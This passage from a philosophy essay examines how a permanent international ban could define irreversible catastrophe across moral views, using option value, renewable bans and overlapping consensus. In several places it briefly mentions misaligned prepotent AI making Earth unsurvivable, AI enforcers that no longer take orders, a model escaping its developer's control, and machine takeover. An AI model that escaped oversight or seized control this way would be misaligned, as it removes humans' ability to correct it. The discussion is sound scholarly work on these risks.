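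They would also disagree about space settlement. The total utilitarian could invoke the treaty against a permanent ban on leaving the solar system, and the strict negative utilitarian could invoke it against unlimited settlement. The presentist would see little reason to invoke it against either.

Greaves observes that people with different values will disagree either about which events are existential catastrophes or about how bad those catastrophes are. She doesn't find either kind of disagreement clearly better for the purpose of discussion. For a prohibition, however, disagreement about which events count is much worse, because enforcers must know whether the rule covers an act before they can stop it, but they don't need to know how bad the act is.

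The treaty's signatories would therefore have to decide whose values the enforcers should use. If they choose one view, the treaty is no longer neutral. If the treaty forbids every act that is wrong under any signatory's view, it rules out both unlimited settlement of space and a permanent ban on leaving the solar system. If it forbids only acts that are wrong under every view, the signatories could list those acts without referring to value.

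## Definitions that name only facts

Signatories to a treaty could avoid arguing about what "value" means if the treaty defined irreversible catastrophe by outcomes that anyone can recognise, such as the death of every human being. These definitions are descriptive because they contain no evaluative words.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) focus on human extinction rather than on global catastrophes in general because extinction is relatively concrete and because people broadly agree that it matters whether humanity survives. Their subject is what they call prepotent AI, which would transform the Earth in ways humans could not stop. An AI is aligned if it behaves in accordance with the values of some person or group. But alignment is hard to define when the group is all of humanity, and someone would also have to decide where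 "not very well aligned" ends and "misaligned" begins. Critch and Krueger draw the line at survival, calling a prepotent system misaligned if deploying it would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive.

People can measure many of the conditions that Critch and Krueger mention, such as oxygen, liquid water, air pressure, temperature and radiation. A total utilitarian and a strict negative utilitarian would measure the same temperature.

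The definition of "unstoppable" is descriptive too. A change is unstoppable if no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. This is stricter than defining lock-in by probability. A world tyranny that human rulers still controlled would not be unstoppable, however unlikely the rulers were to relent, because they and their subjects could all agree to end it. It would become unstoppable if the rulers handed enforcement to AI systems that no longer took orders from anyone.

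Critch and Krueger leave open two questions that anyone drafting a prohibition would have to answer. The first is which choices count as voluntary. They note that humanity could die out willingly on a planet that was still habitable, and suggest that readers may sometimes need to take "human extinction" to mean involuntary extinction. That reading would distinguish killing everyone from everyone choosing not to have children. But if a government taxed parents so heavily that nobody could afford a child, people would disagree about whether the last generation had chosen freely. The second question is what it means to "bring about" unsurvivable conditions. If one AI system builds a second, and the second makes the Earth uninhabitable, it is unclear whether the first system brought that about.

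### Collapse, disempowerment and body counts

A rule against extinction alone would permit a permanent tyranny. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes:

- Extinction, when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse, when humans permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation.
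- Permanent disempowerment, when humans permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it, even if they are numerous and prosperous.

Extinction is the easiest of these to recognise. A disaster that killed billions, or left the survivors unable to have children, would not yet be extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no numerical threshold for collapse. Anyone measuring it would have to specify which functions of civilisation matter, how much of each has been lost, and what would count as restoring them. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that identifying disempowerment requires moral judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests are represented.

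They also warn that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a particular date shows that a collapse is irreversible. That is logically correct, but enforcers have to act before they know the outcome. They would need a rule of thumb, such as treating a collapse as irreversible if the chance of recovery is below 1 per cent. Whoever chose that figure would have to weigh the harm of allowing a permanent collapse against the harm of forbidding something that would not have caused one.

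Legislators have already chosen figures of this kind for ordinary laws. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control or giving expert help with a biological weapon. The threshold was 100 people until the bill's final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. New York and Illinois later adopted 50 as well, as does a bill still under discussion in Massachusetts. The European Union's list of serious incidents is broader and includes irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,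 violations of fundamental rights and serious environmental harm. A court can apply the Californian figures without a theory of population ethics. But the Californian definition doesn't require the harm to be irreversible, and legislators can change the figures later.

The table applies three descriptive criteria to the test acts. Nobody designed them for a permanent prohibition, but they show what a list of such criteria could miss.

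| Test act | No humans left | Conditions humans cannot survive | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Everyone choosing childlessness | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Permanent world tyranny | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it commits a massacre |
| Unlimited settlement of space | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
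| Happy digital minds | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Suffering digital minds | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ban on leaving the solar system | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the three covers the creation of suffering digital minds, which total utilitarians and people with suffering-focused views both regard as terrible. The signatories could add a line about creating more than a billion minds in severe pain. "Pain" is arguably a descriptive word, but nobody yet knows how to check whether a digital mind feels any, so a definition can avoid evaluative words and still be impossible to apply.

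### Greaves's dilemma

Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. For example, it might suit some scientific settings that discourage evaluative language. She thinks researchers could instead keep the general concept evaluative and study particular events, such as lock-in caused by AI, in more neutral terms.

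People with different values will disagree either about which events qualify or about how bad those events are. The other possible advantage of a descriptive definition is that it leaves only the second disagreement.

That disagreement is less of a problem for a prohibition, but it would return when the signatories had to pay for enforcement. They could agree on what the treaty forbids and still disagree about the budget. Suppose that inspecting every biology laboratory would cut the annual risk of extinction by one in a million. A total utilitarian who expects 10^16 future lives would think this saved ten billion lives in expectation each year. A presentist, who counts only the eight billion people alive today, would put the figure at 8,000. A strict negative utilitarian might think the inspections made things worse.

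### Which losses are irreversible

Taken literally, "irreversible" applies to everything or to nothing. Sunstein pointed out that every act is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way. Greaves raises the opposite possibility, that no future ever becomes strictly impossible. Even if humanity died out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore it exactly. A usable criterion has to specify which features of the world must be recoverable and how likely the recovery must be.

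In environmental disputes, whether harm counts as irreversible depends on which features people consider. Suppose a dam floods a valley. Engineers could later drain the reservoir and villagers could rebuild their houses, but nobody could bring back a fish species that lived only in that river. Someone who loves wilderness might add that the valley can never again be a place people have left alone. People can agree on what happened to the valley and still disagree about whether the dam did irreversible harm, because they care about different things.

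Values play a plainer role in Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility. People who object to the loss of a species often mean that it was unique, so no amount of any other good could make up for losing it. Whether a species is irreplaceable in this sense depends partly on its value, so a biologist can't determine it by studying the species.

### Whose deaths count

Even a definition of extinction has to say who must survive. Greaves starts with the extinction of the human species and revises this definition in several ways. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will stop supporting life, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe in a sense that should affect our decisions. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species, or gave way to machines as intelligent and sentient as we are, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.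 Humanity would also survive if people had moved to other planets, but an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for our disappearance. She ends up with the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

This is a better account of what many people fear, but it is harder to apply without a moral view. "Premature" implies some idea of how long humanity ought to last, or at least could have lasted. "Sentient" raises the problem of checking whether machines feel anything. Frick, who thinks humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, would not accept machines as a substitute. Sienicki and Sienicki choose the biological definition, and say that anyone who thinks successors could carry on humanity's future would have to revise the classification. If sentient machines peacefully replaced human beings, humanity would be extinct on the biological definition but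 not on Greaves's.

Death tolls have the same difficulty. If a threshold of 50 deaths included animals, any large slaughterhouse would cross it every day. If it included digital minds, someone would have to decide what counts as the death of one. A technician who deletes 51 identical running copies of a mind might have killed 51 people, or one, or nobody if there is a backup. Counting only humans makes the threshold much easier to apply but leaves out most of the beings that matter on a suffering-focused view.

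### Compared with what

As far as anyone knows, everyone now alive will die whatever we do. A criterion based on deaths must therefore refer to deaths that come sooner than they would in some alternative scenario, and someone has to specify that scenario.

Whether a permanent ban on superintelligence shortens anyone's life depends on the baseline, even though the facts about how long each person lives under the ban stay the same. The ban shortens nobody's life compared with a future in which people keep dying at today's rates. Compared with Bostrom's future of 1,400-year lives, it deprives each living person of 1,360 years, which is 34 times the 40 years they would lose on the first baseline if they were killed today.

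How much the ban on leaving the solar system takes away also depends on the baseline. Compared with life as it is now, the ban takes nothing away from anyone, because people on Earth go on living much as before, but it could take away 10^32 lives compared with the future that would have happened without it.

One might instead use as the baseline the world as it would be if the signatory did nothing. This would let a signatory stand by while an asteroid approached, because doing nothing could never leave the world worse than the baseline. People who see a deep moral difference between causing a disaster and failing to prevent one might welcome this result, but most consequentialists would not.

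### Whether the loss must last

Greaves's example "Short-lived astronomical suffering" challenges the assumption made so far that a criterion of catastrophic irreversibility should cover only losses that last. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people whose whole lives are torture, more than the expected number of people who will live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

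With enough victims, a temporary loss reduces the expected value of the future by as much as human extinction would. Greaves nevertheless suggests, for a practical reason, that we might want to exclude this case by requiring the loss to be permanent. She considers the case unrealistic, and the cases that worry people in the real world would depress welfare throughout humanity's future.

Someone with a suffering-focused view could reply that nothing after 2200 undoes what happened to the victims. The usual definitions of s-risk don't require the suffering to last, and it would be odd for a permanent ban on creating suffering minds to make an exception for suffering that is meant to end within two centuries. The example may also become more realistic if digital minds are possible, since someone with enough computers might create and delete a huge number of them in a few years. An assumption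 that is reasonable when discussing present dangers is riskier in a rule that would have to hold for millions of years.

"Permanent" is also ambiguous, as Greaves points out in a note. If we assess the future from the 2020s onwards, it will always be true that the sadist destroyed a large share of its expected value. If we instead assess the future afresh at each later date, no value is missing after 2200. A criterion would have to use the second reading to exclude this case.

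The war that kills 99 per cent of people is ambiguous in a similar way. If the survivors rebuild within a few centuries, the damage to civilisation is reversed, but the deaths are not. A definition based on irreversibility for individuals therefore favours the presentist's verdict on such a war, while one based on irreversibility for civilisation favours the total utilitarian's.

### Counting the futures an act removes

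Perhaps we could avoid deciding which losses matter by counting how many possible futures an act rules out. An act that left only a few would count as catastrophic, however people valued the futures it removed.

Suppose there are five possible futures: humanity is extinct, happy on Earth, miserable on Earth, happy in space, or miserable in space. A permanent ban on settling space removes two of the five. If we split the two space futures into 100 kinds in total, for example by which stars people settle or how they govern themselves, the ban removes 100 of 103 futures. The table also shows what happens if we split the Earth futures into 100 kinds instead. We assume that settlement, once it has gone far enough, rules out both extinction and a return to living only on Earth.

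| How we divide the futures | Killing everyone removes | The ban on settlement removes | Unlimited settlement removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five futures | 4 of 5 (80 per cent) | 2 of 5 (40 per cent) | 3 of 5 (60 per cent) |
| Space futures split into 100 kinds | 102 of 103 (99 per cent) | 100 of 103 (97 per cent) | 3 of 103 (3 per cent) |
| Earth futures split into 100 kinds | 102 of 103 (99 per cent) | 2 of 103 (2 per cent) | 101 of 103 (98 per cent) |

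The acts are the same in every row. When the space futures are split, the ban looks almost as bad as killing everyone, which is the total utilitarian's verdict. When the Earth futures are split, unlimited settlement looks almost that bad, which is closer to the suffering-focused verdict. Judging which division is right requires judging which differences between futures are important enough to count.

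Counting every possible arrangement of matter as a separate future would settle the dispute in the total utilitarian's favour, although this method might seem more objective and makes no reference to welfare. The reachable universe contains vastly more matter than Earth does, so nearly all the arrangements that people could bring about would involve settling space.

Weighting each future by its probability solves the problem of division, because splitting a future into 100 kinds also splits its probability. If humanity has a 30 per cent chance of settling space, the ban removes 30 per cent of the total probability however finely we divide that future. But removing a likely disaster then also counts as a great loss. If a permanent world tyranny were 95 per cent likely, a constitution that made tyranny impossible would remove 95 per cent of the probability and count as a catastrophe. To correct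 this, we would have to give bad futures less weight than good ones, and people disagree about which futures are bad.

Every version of the count also needs a rule for when a future is no longer available. In Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling, the free futures are still possible. They count as removed if we ignore futures less likely than 2 per cent, but as available if we ignore only those less likely than half a per cent.

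### Two factual rules with opposite effects

Greaves describes how someone can make an evaluative definition more descriptive by replacing its evaluative words with a description of the cases they think are most important in practice. Their choice of cases depends on their own values and their beliefs about what is likely to happen, so a person with different values or beliefs may think the new definition matches the old one poorly.

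Suppose two of the treaty's signatories each propose replacing the phrase "destroys most of the value of the future" with a rule stated in factual terms. The total utilitarian proposes that nobody may stop people from leaving the solar system, while the strict negative utilitarian proposes that nobody may leave. Neither rule contains an evaluative word. An inspector could enforce either one by observation, without taking a position on population ethics, and the signatories could check the inspector's work.

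A descriptive criterion can therefore be neutral in application, unlike the evaluative criteria. Enforcers wouldn't have to decide whose values to use and would have less room to bring in their own. But somebody must still choose between the two rules, and observations through the telescope can't settle that choice. Whether the choice has neutrality of justification depends on the arguments for it. A ban on killing everyone could be neutral in this sense if its supporters pointed out that people of many moral outlooks oppose mass murder, but not if they could defend the ban only by assuming that a future full of people is better than an empty one.

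## Keeping options open as a common standard

The total utilitarian's rule would permanently protect space settlement, which the strict negative utilitarian's rule would permanently prevent. The signatories could instead forbid any act that settles such a question before people know more. Under this standard, an irreversible act is catastrophic if it closes off important choices too early. Nearly everyone would rather decide with more information than with less, so it seems that nobody would have to give up their values to accept the standard.

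A standard of keeping options open would forbid killing everyone, a permanent world tyranny and a permanent ban on leaving the solar system. For now, it would also forbid unlimited space settlement, since nobody could recall the settlers. It would probably forbid creating vast numbers of happy digital minds, since nobody could cancel the claims those minds would have. Universal childlessness is a harder case, because forbidding it takes a choice from people now alive to preserve choices for people who might come later. The standard is weakest on the creation of suffering digital minds, which a rule about options alone might permit because it need not leave humanity with fewer choices.

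### What waiting is worth

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists developed the idea for environmental decisions, starting with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a planned ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

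The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the reasoning with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows what the farms would yield but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain species nobody has studied. An ordinary analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever, but leaves out preserving it for now, learning more about it and then deciding. Quasi-option value is the amount by which the value of waiting exceeds that of the better immediate commitment.

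The model also counts against preserving the forest forever. Waiting preserves it just as well in the first period and still allows permanent preservation later, so waiting is the better policy if there is any chance that farmland will prove the better use. By the same reasoning, someone unsure about settling space should prefer a temporary ban to a permanent one.

Suppose that settling space has a 0.7 probability of turning out well, an outcome worth +10, and a 0.3 probability of turning out badly, an outcome worth −10. Never settling is worth 0. Waiting one period reduces the value by 1 and reveals whether settlement would turn out well.

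- Settling now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Waiting, and then settling only if it would turn out well, is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

Waiting is better by 2, assuming that whoever decides later will act on what they learn. Suppose instead that they have a probability q of settling even after learning that it would turn out badly. Waiting is then worth 6 − 3q, which is better than settling now only when q is below 2/3.

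Someone who counts only the bad outcome, and sees no loss in delay, values settling now at −3, waiting at −3q and a permanent ban at 0, so they prefer the ban whenever q is above zero. People between these two positions give the bad outcome w times its ordinary weight, so they value settling now at 7 − 3w and waiting at 6 − 3wq.

| Weight on the bad outcome | Settling now | Waiting, q = 0 | Waiting, q = 0.3 | Permanent ban |
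|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 10 | −23 | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| 100 | −293 | 6 | −84 | 0 |
| Only the bad outcome counts, and delay is free | −3 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

If later deciders are certain to act on what they learn, nobody in the table has a reason to prefer the ban to waiting. If q is 0.3, only the person in the first row still prefers to wait. Someone with a weight of 100 should want the ban unless q is below 0.02.

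A total utilitarian might worry about the opposite mistake, that later deciders will refuse to settle even after learning that it would go well. If they do this with probability r and make no other mistakes, waiting is worth 6 − 7r, so settling now is better once r is above about 29 per cent. A rule that keeps options open therefore favours people who trust later deciders, and both total utilitarians and people with suffering-focused views could have reasons not to trust them.

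### The long reflection

In the example, people wait to learn a fact. But two people who give suffering 98 and 100 times the weight of happiness can agree on all the facts about a settled universe and still disagree about whether it should exist. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if more information can't resolve the ignorance. It also describes research on Costa Rican forests, where quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. If the same holds for space, progress in ethics as well as in science would make waiting much more useful.

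Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a period called the long reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a stable state of the world in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the most flourishing society would be. The essay treats this as one version of "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future even though it doesn't yet know what that future is. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life can still see that a good education will help. Similarly, the essay suggests, a society could aim for things that are useful whatever it later decides to do, such as scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and a wide range of possible futures.

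Concern for freedom can lead to a similar position. In *The freedom of future people*, Schmidt (2023) argues that liberals, who care about which options are open to people now, should also care about the options open to people in the distant future. He thinks this view is surprisingly robust to disagreements in population ethics. But he reports that most theorists think a person's freedom depends on the quality of her options as well as their number, and people with different values will judge quality differently.

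Some people also reject open-ended reflection itself. MacAskill has written that if some values are going to be locked in, they should be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Schliesser (2023) replies in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* that preserving a plurality of values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which means tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views as well. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who held that our basic interest is in not being forced to take part in ends we find repugnant, rather than in being able to choose our own. Someone who thinks creating digital minds is sacrilege may not regard another century of debate about it as neutral, especially if the debate includes experiments.

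Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people may gain the technology to edit their own beliefs, which would sharpen this conflict. A religious zealot could then choose to be certain of his faith forever. This closes off a choice, and if enough people did it, the whole society might lose the ability to change its mind. A rule that keeps options open would have to forbid this at some point, and the zealot could fairly complain that the rule prohibits what his religion values most.

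### Options that vanish when people need them

People who are unsure whether the future will be good often use option value as a reason to prevent extinction. They argue that survivors can always end civilisation later, but nobody can restart it after extinction. Oswald-Drummond (2023), in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, objects that the people living in the worst futures would be the least able or willing to end civilisation. If they could reflect carefully and coordinate, their world probably wouldn't be so bad.

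Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, expect most of the badness in the future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. Such agents would make worse decisions about space than we could make now. Even well-meaning settlers might be unable to stop once they had spread out among the stars, because the distances would make it hard to coordinate.

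In the worked example, q is the chance that later deciders go ahead with settlement if it would turn out badly. It can be high even if most possible deciders are wise. Suppose they would ignore the evidence in only a quarter of all futures, but settlement would turn out badly in all of those. The total probability that settlement would turn out badly is 0.3, so q is 0.25/0.3, or about 83 per cent. Waiting is then worth 3.5, less than settling now, even to someone who gives good and bad outcomes equal weight.

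Lukas Gloor makes much the same objection but thinks part of the argument holds. Our descendants will know more about the world and may discover considerations that change how we think about suffering. Some suffering would also be left to prevent even after careful reflection. He concludes that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important for someone unsure about suffering-focused views, but not enough to make it a top priority for someone nearly convinced of them.

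A commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post replied instead that the objection applies only to using option value as a reason to prevent extinction. This seems right, and it matters for a permanent prohibition. Preventing a world tyranny, or a takeover by machines that don't care about anyone, also keeps options open by leaving decisions to people who might make them well. Anyone who relies on option value should therefore prioritize preventing these outcomes at least as much as preventing extinction.

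Another commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that humans who reflected carefully might still accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or endorse harsh retribution. The commenter thought the argument from option value works best when the options are one's own, since humanity might use its options to do the opposite of what one wants. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view can reasonably think this, and better institutions for reflection wouldn't necessarily reassure them.

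### What delay costs

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that waiting usually reduces the total benefit of an act and sometimes means missing the opportunity. People with different moral views disagree greatly about how large these losses are.

For total utilitarians, one drawback of waiting is that galaxies are moving out of reach. Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that we lose about one part in five billion of them each year. At that rate, a thousand years of reflection would lose one part in five million of what humanity could reach. In the worked example, the loss from waiting was 1, or a tenth of the value of a good outcome. Losing that much at Ord's rate would take a delay of about 500 million years.

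Danger is a much bigger drawback of waiting. If humanity had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying itself in each year of waiting, a century of waiting would reduce the expected value of a good future by about a tenth. Total utilitarians should therefore be happy to wait a very long time if the world is safe, but much less willing if it isn't.

Presentists, who care mainly about people now alive, have to count deaths. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, a year's delay would make a presentist lose a share of what they value roughly 40 million times as large as the share a total utilitarian would lose in galaxies. A thousand-year reflection without superintelligence would outlast everyone presentists care about. In most of Bostrom's scenarios where waiting is worthwhile,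 the best delay for existing people is under ten years. Presentists would lose much less if only space settlement were postponed, since few people now alive need to leave the solar system to live longer.

Bostrom also counts continued suffering among humans and animals as a downside of forgoing superintelligence. For someone with a suffering-focused view, each year of delay may mean another year of factory farming and of suffering in the wild that nobody can relieve. But they may also fear that superintelligence would create far more suffering than it relieved, in which case the delay could be well worth it.

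Delay can itself be irreversible. The OECD makes this point about climate policy. If governments act early, they can't recover the money they spend, but if they wait, they can't undo the warming that happens in the meantime. Delaying superintelligence has the same structure, since either building it or waiting may cause a permanent loss. A rule to avoid irreversible losses until more is known therefore can't by itself settle whether to wait.

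### Permanent rules against permanence

A standard against closing off choices seems to rule out any permanent prohibition, even one that enforces the standard, because permanent prohibitions themselves close off choices. MacAskill calls a version of this problem the lock-in paradox. People may first have to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in the world's values for good.

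Locking in nothing wouldn't avoid the paradox for long, for a reason Finnveden and colleagues give. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a 0.1 per cent annual chance of a permanent tyranny, for example, the chance of avoiding one is only about 37 per cent over 1,000 years and almost zero over 10,000. A long reflection would therefore need strong protection against tyranny for as long as it lasted.

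Constitutions already remove some choices to protect others. Schmidt cites the German constitution's "eternity clause", which is meant to put certain basic principles beyond amendment. But German courts and politicians interpret that clause, and their successors could read it differently or adopt a new constitution. If AI systems enforced a constitution, people could reload the original system to settle any dispute. Forethought compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and treating their views as decisive. A mistake in the text, or in the founders' understanding of it, could then last as long as the institution did.

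### Temporary and renewable bans

The simplest way to reduce this danger is to give the ban an end date. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. It also suggests reauthorisation clauses, especially in treaties about space or the rights of digital beings, which would require countries to approve a treaty again periodically.

For irreversible acts, though, the choice of default has a large effect. Suppose a ban on settling space lapses unless countries renew it every 50 years, and each vote has an independent 90 per cent chance of renewing it. The chance that the ban survives 20 votes, or 1,000 years, is about 12 per cent. This rule favours supporters of settlement, because they have to win only one vote. A ban that stays in force until a large majority repeals it favours opponents of settlement.

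A compromise would be to let the ban lapse only after three failed votes in a row. On the same assumptions, the chance of its lapsing within 1,000 years falls below 2 per cent. But a generation with good reasons to settle would have to wait at least a century after the first failed vote, and most of the people who voted would die before the ban could lapse.

Temporary bans can also become permanent without anyone having planned it. Countries would have to build much of the inspection and enforcement system at the start, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that extending an institution's life might then take little extra effort. The institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and later extend that to centuries. The advantage is that nobody has to decide at the outset what to make permanent, but whoever controls the system when the ban is due to end will be able to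 extend the ban.

Bostrom observes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a global treaty of unlimited duration banning advanced AI, but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. If so, they are relying on later people to recognise when building it has become safe and to lift the ban.

A better remedy may be to restrict how a ban can change, but not when. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except "a few endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The institution would resist coups and gradual drift, but people could still change its rules through the approved process. This comes closest to reconciling a durable ban with open options, because the ban lasts only as long as people support it.

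The process would still have to be fairly permanent, and its details would favour some views over others. If digital minds can vote, someone could create ten billion of them with chosen preferences and outvote everyone now alive. If they can't, a future society might consist mostly of beings with no say over the rules that bind them. Moral reflection is also open to abuse. Finnveden and colleagues note that a sufficiently conservative institution could shield its AI systems from any reasoning that might change their values, and so halt progress in philosophy. It could do this while claiming to welcome better arguments.

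These remedies suit some acts better than others. A renewable ban makes most sense for space settlement or the creation of happy digital minds, because people might well learn something that changes their view. Few people would want a ban on killing everyone to need renewal every 50 years, since a single lapse could lead to extinction.

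## Agreement on a list of prohibited acts for different reasons

People of almost any moral outlook would want a ban on killing everyone to be permanent. The signatories might therefore do better to drop the general criterion and list particular acts that all of them want to forbid, each for their own reasons. Finnveden and colleagues think many groups would agree that some catastrophes must not happen even once, such as the use of weapons that could bring down civilisation or the permanent entrenchment of bad and inflexible values. They mention the idea only briefly and don't defend it. The weapons example is more promising, because people who agree that bad values must never become permanent may still disagree about which values are bad.

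### Agreeing without a shared theory

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the political philosopher John Rawls argues that people in a free society will always hold incompatible views about the meaning and purpose of life, and that a government could make them all adopt one view only by oppressing them. He therefore looks for principles of justice that people can support for different reasons. In his main example, a religious believer supports the basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, and a follower of Kant or Mill supports them because of a liberal moral theory. A third person has no wider theory but thinks these liberties normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls calls this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

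Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, such as a treaty between two hostile states that each will break as soon as it benefits from doing so. Toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century could only be a modus vivendi, because both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy. Rawls distinguishes the two kinds of agreement by asking whether each party would keep to the terms if it became dominant.

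By this test, one treaty can be an overlapping consensus for some signatories and a modus vivendi for others. Total utilitarians who came to control the world would keep a ban on killing everyone as long as they expected humans to have the best future available, but they might repeal it if they could replace humans with happier digital minds. Rawls had a similar worry that utilitarians might not uphold the basic liberties, since suppressing some people's liberties might maximise total welfare. He hoped utilitarians could revise their theory enough to join the consensus.

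AI could make Rawls's distinction less important in practice. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups that seriously disagree could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, and give them the military power to enforce it. If this worked, even a truce would survive a change in the balance of power. But the ban could also outlast everyone's support for it, and enforcing it then would look much like the oppression Rawls wanted to avoid. Rawls also meant his theory for the institutions of a single democracy. He accepted Kant's view that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or constantly troubled by civil war, so he might well have opposed the body that enforced a global ban.

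The signatories may not even need to agree on principles. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes how judges with very different philosophies decide cases together. They reach what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which they agree on the result and a modest reason for it without trying to agree on deeper reasons. For example, people can agree to protect endangered species even if some believe we have duties to nature, some worry about ecosystems and others hope obscure species will yield medicines.

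Sunstein says Rawls is more interested in how people who disagree about particular cases can agree on abstractions, whereas Sunstein is more interested in how people who disagree about abstractions can agree on particular cases. People can agree on an abstraction without settling much. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but they disagree about abortion. When legislators agree only that a regulation must be "reasonable", officials who took no part in the agreement have to decide what that word means. The treaty against destroying most of the value of the future had this weakness, and a list of acts would largely avoid it.

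However, a list gives little guidance about cases nobody foresaw. Suppose all parties agree to ban killing everyone, and people later learn to copy human minds onto computers by a process that destroys the body. A total utilitarian might say nobody has died if the copies are happy. Frick, who wants to preserve humanity for its own sake, might say the human species has ended. The signatories never had to discuss their reasons, so the enforcers have no agreed purpose to consult. Judges can argue about such a case when it arises, but the people who wrote a permanent ban won't be there to do so. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein says that agreements on abstract formulas are crucial to making constitutions, while agreements on particular practices are crucial to living under them. A permanent ban would probably need both kinds of agreement.

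### Why most people might want humanity to survive

In *Existential risk as common cause*, Leech (2018) imagines someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. This person has a reason to prevent extinction, because it would end all art. The same argument works for friendship, knowledge, justice and more than a hundred other things on a list that Leech borrows from Caspar Oesterheld.

Leech wants to show that people with all these values should make preventing extinction a priority, which also requires that extinction be fairly likely soon and that something can be done about it. He puts his confidence at 70 per cent and lists the people he thinks are exempt:

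- people who are almost certain that nobody can affect the risk of extinction
- egoists, and people who put those close to them ahead of any number of strangers
- people who think there are no moral truths
- people who think morality is about honouring values in one's own conduct, not promoting them in the world, such as many Kantians and Aristotelians
- people who reject the use of probabilities in moral decisions, or who think that having more of a good stops mattering once there is enough
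- strict negative utilitarians, anti-natalists and others who think that life, or human life, does more harm than good

Most of these exemptions matter much less for a prohibition. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* distinguishes thinking that reducing a risk is good from thinking that it should take priority, and a signatory only needs to think the ban is worth having. An egoist doesn't want to be killed. A Kantian who sees no duty to promote human survival still has a duty not to commit murder. Someone who puts family first can accept a law that protects everybody's family. Barrett and Schmidt cite Robert Goodin's point that we expect private citizens to favour their friends and relatives but expect legislators to set such ties aside. The main exception is the last group, people who think life or human life does more harm than good.

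A commenter on Leech's post pointed out that the argument also works in reverse. Extinction would end all suffering, cruelty and injustice, so anyone who wants to be rid of these has a reason to welcome it. Leech replied that few people's primary value is to remove such a thing. The response was that even more people recognise these bads than any particular good, and that the question is how much weight each should get. This response seems right. Both good and bad things need someone to experience them or bring them about, so Leech's argument favours survival only for people who expect the good to outweigh the bad. Most people probably do, but the argument then depends on a value judgement that strict negative utilitarians reject.

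Some things on Oesterheld's list, such as nature, might also do better without people. Another commenter replied that most plants and animals will die in 500 million to a billion years as the sun grows brighter, unless somebody shades the Earth or moves them elsewhere. Leech doubted that this would persuade deep ecologists, because he thinks they value whatever would happen without human interference.

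Ord seeks broad support by offering five grounds for preventing an existential catastrophe, and he says that any one of them is enough. He has always found the argument from huge numbers of future people "a bit like a trick", although he can't say where it goes wrong, and he has noticed that it alarms many people in the humanities.

- **The present.** In almost any realistic case, the catastrophe would be terrible for everyone alive at the time.
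- **The future.** It would destroy everything that humanity could go on to become.
- **The past.** Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. We would be the first of about 10,000 generations that failed to pass on what we inherited.
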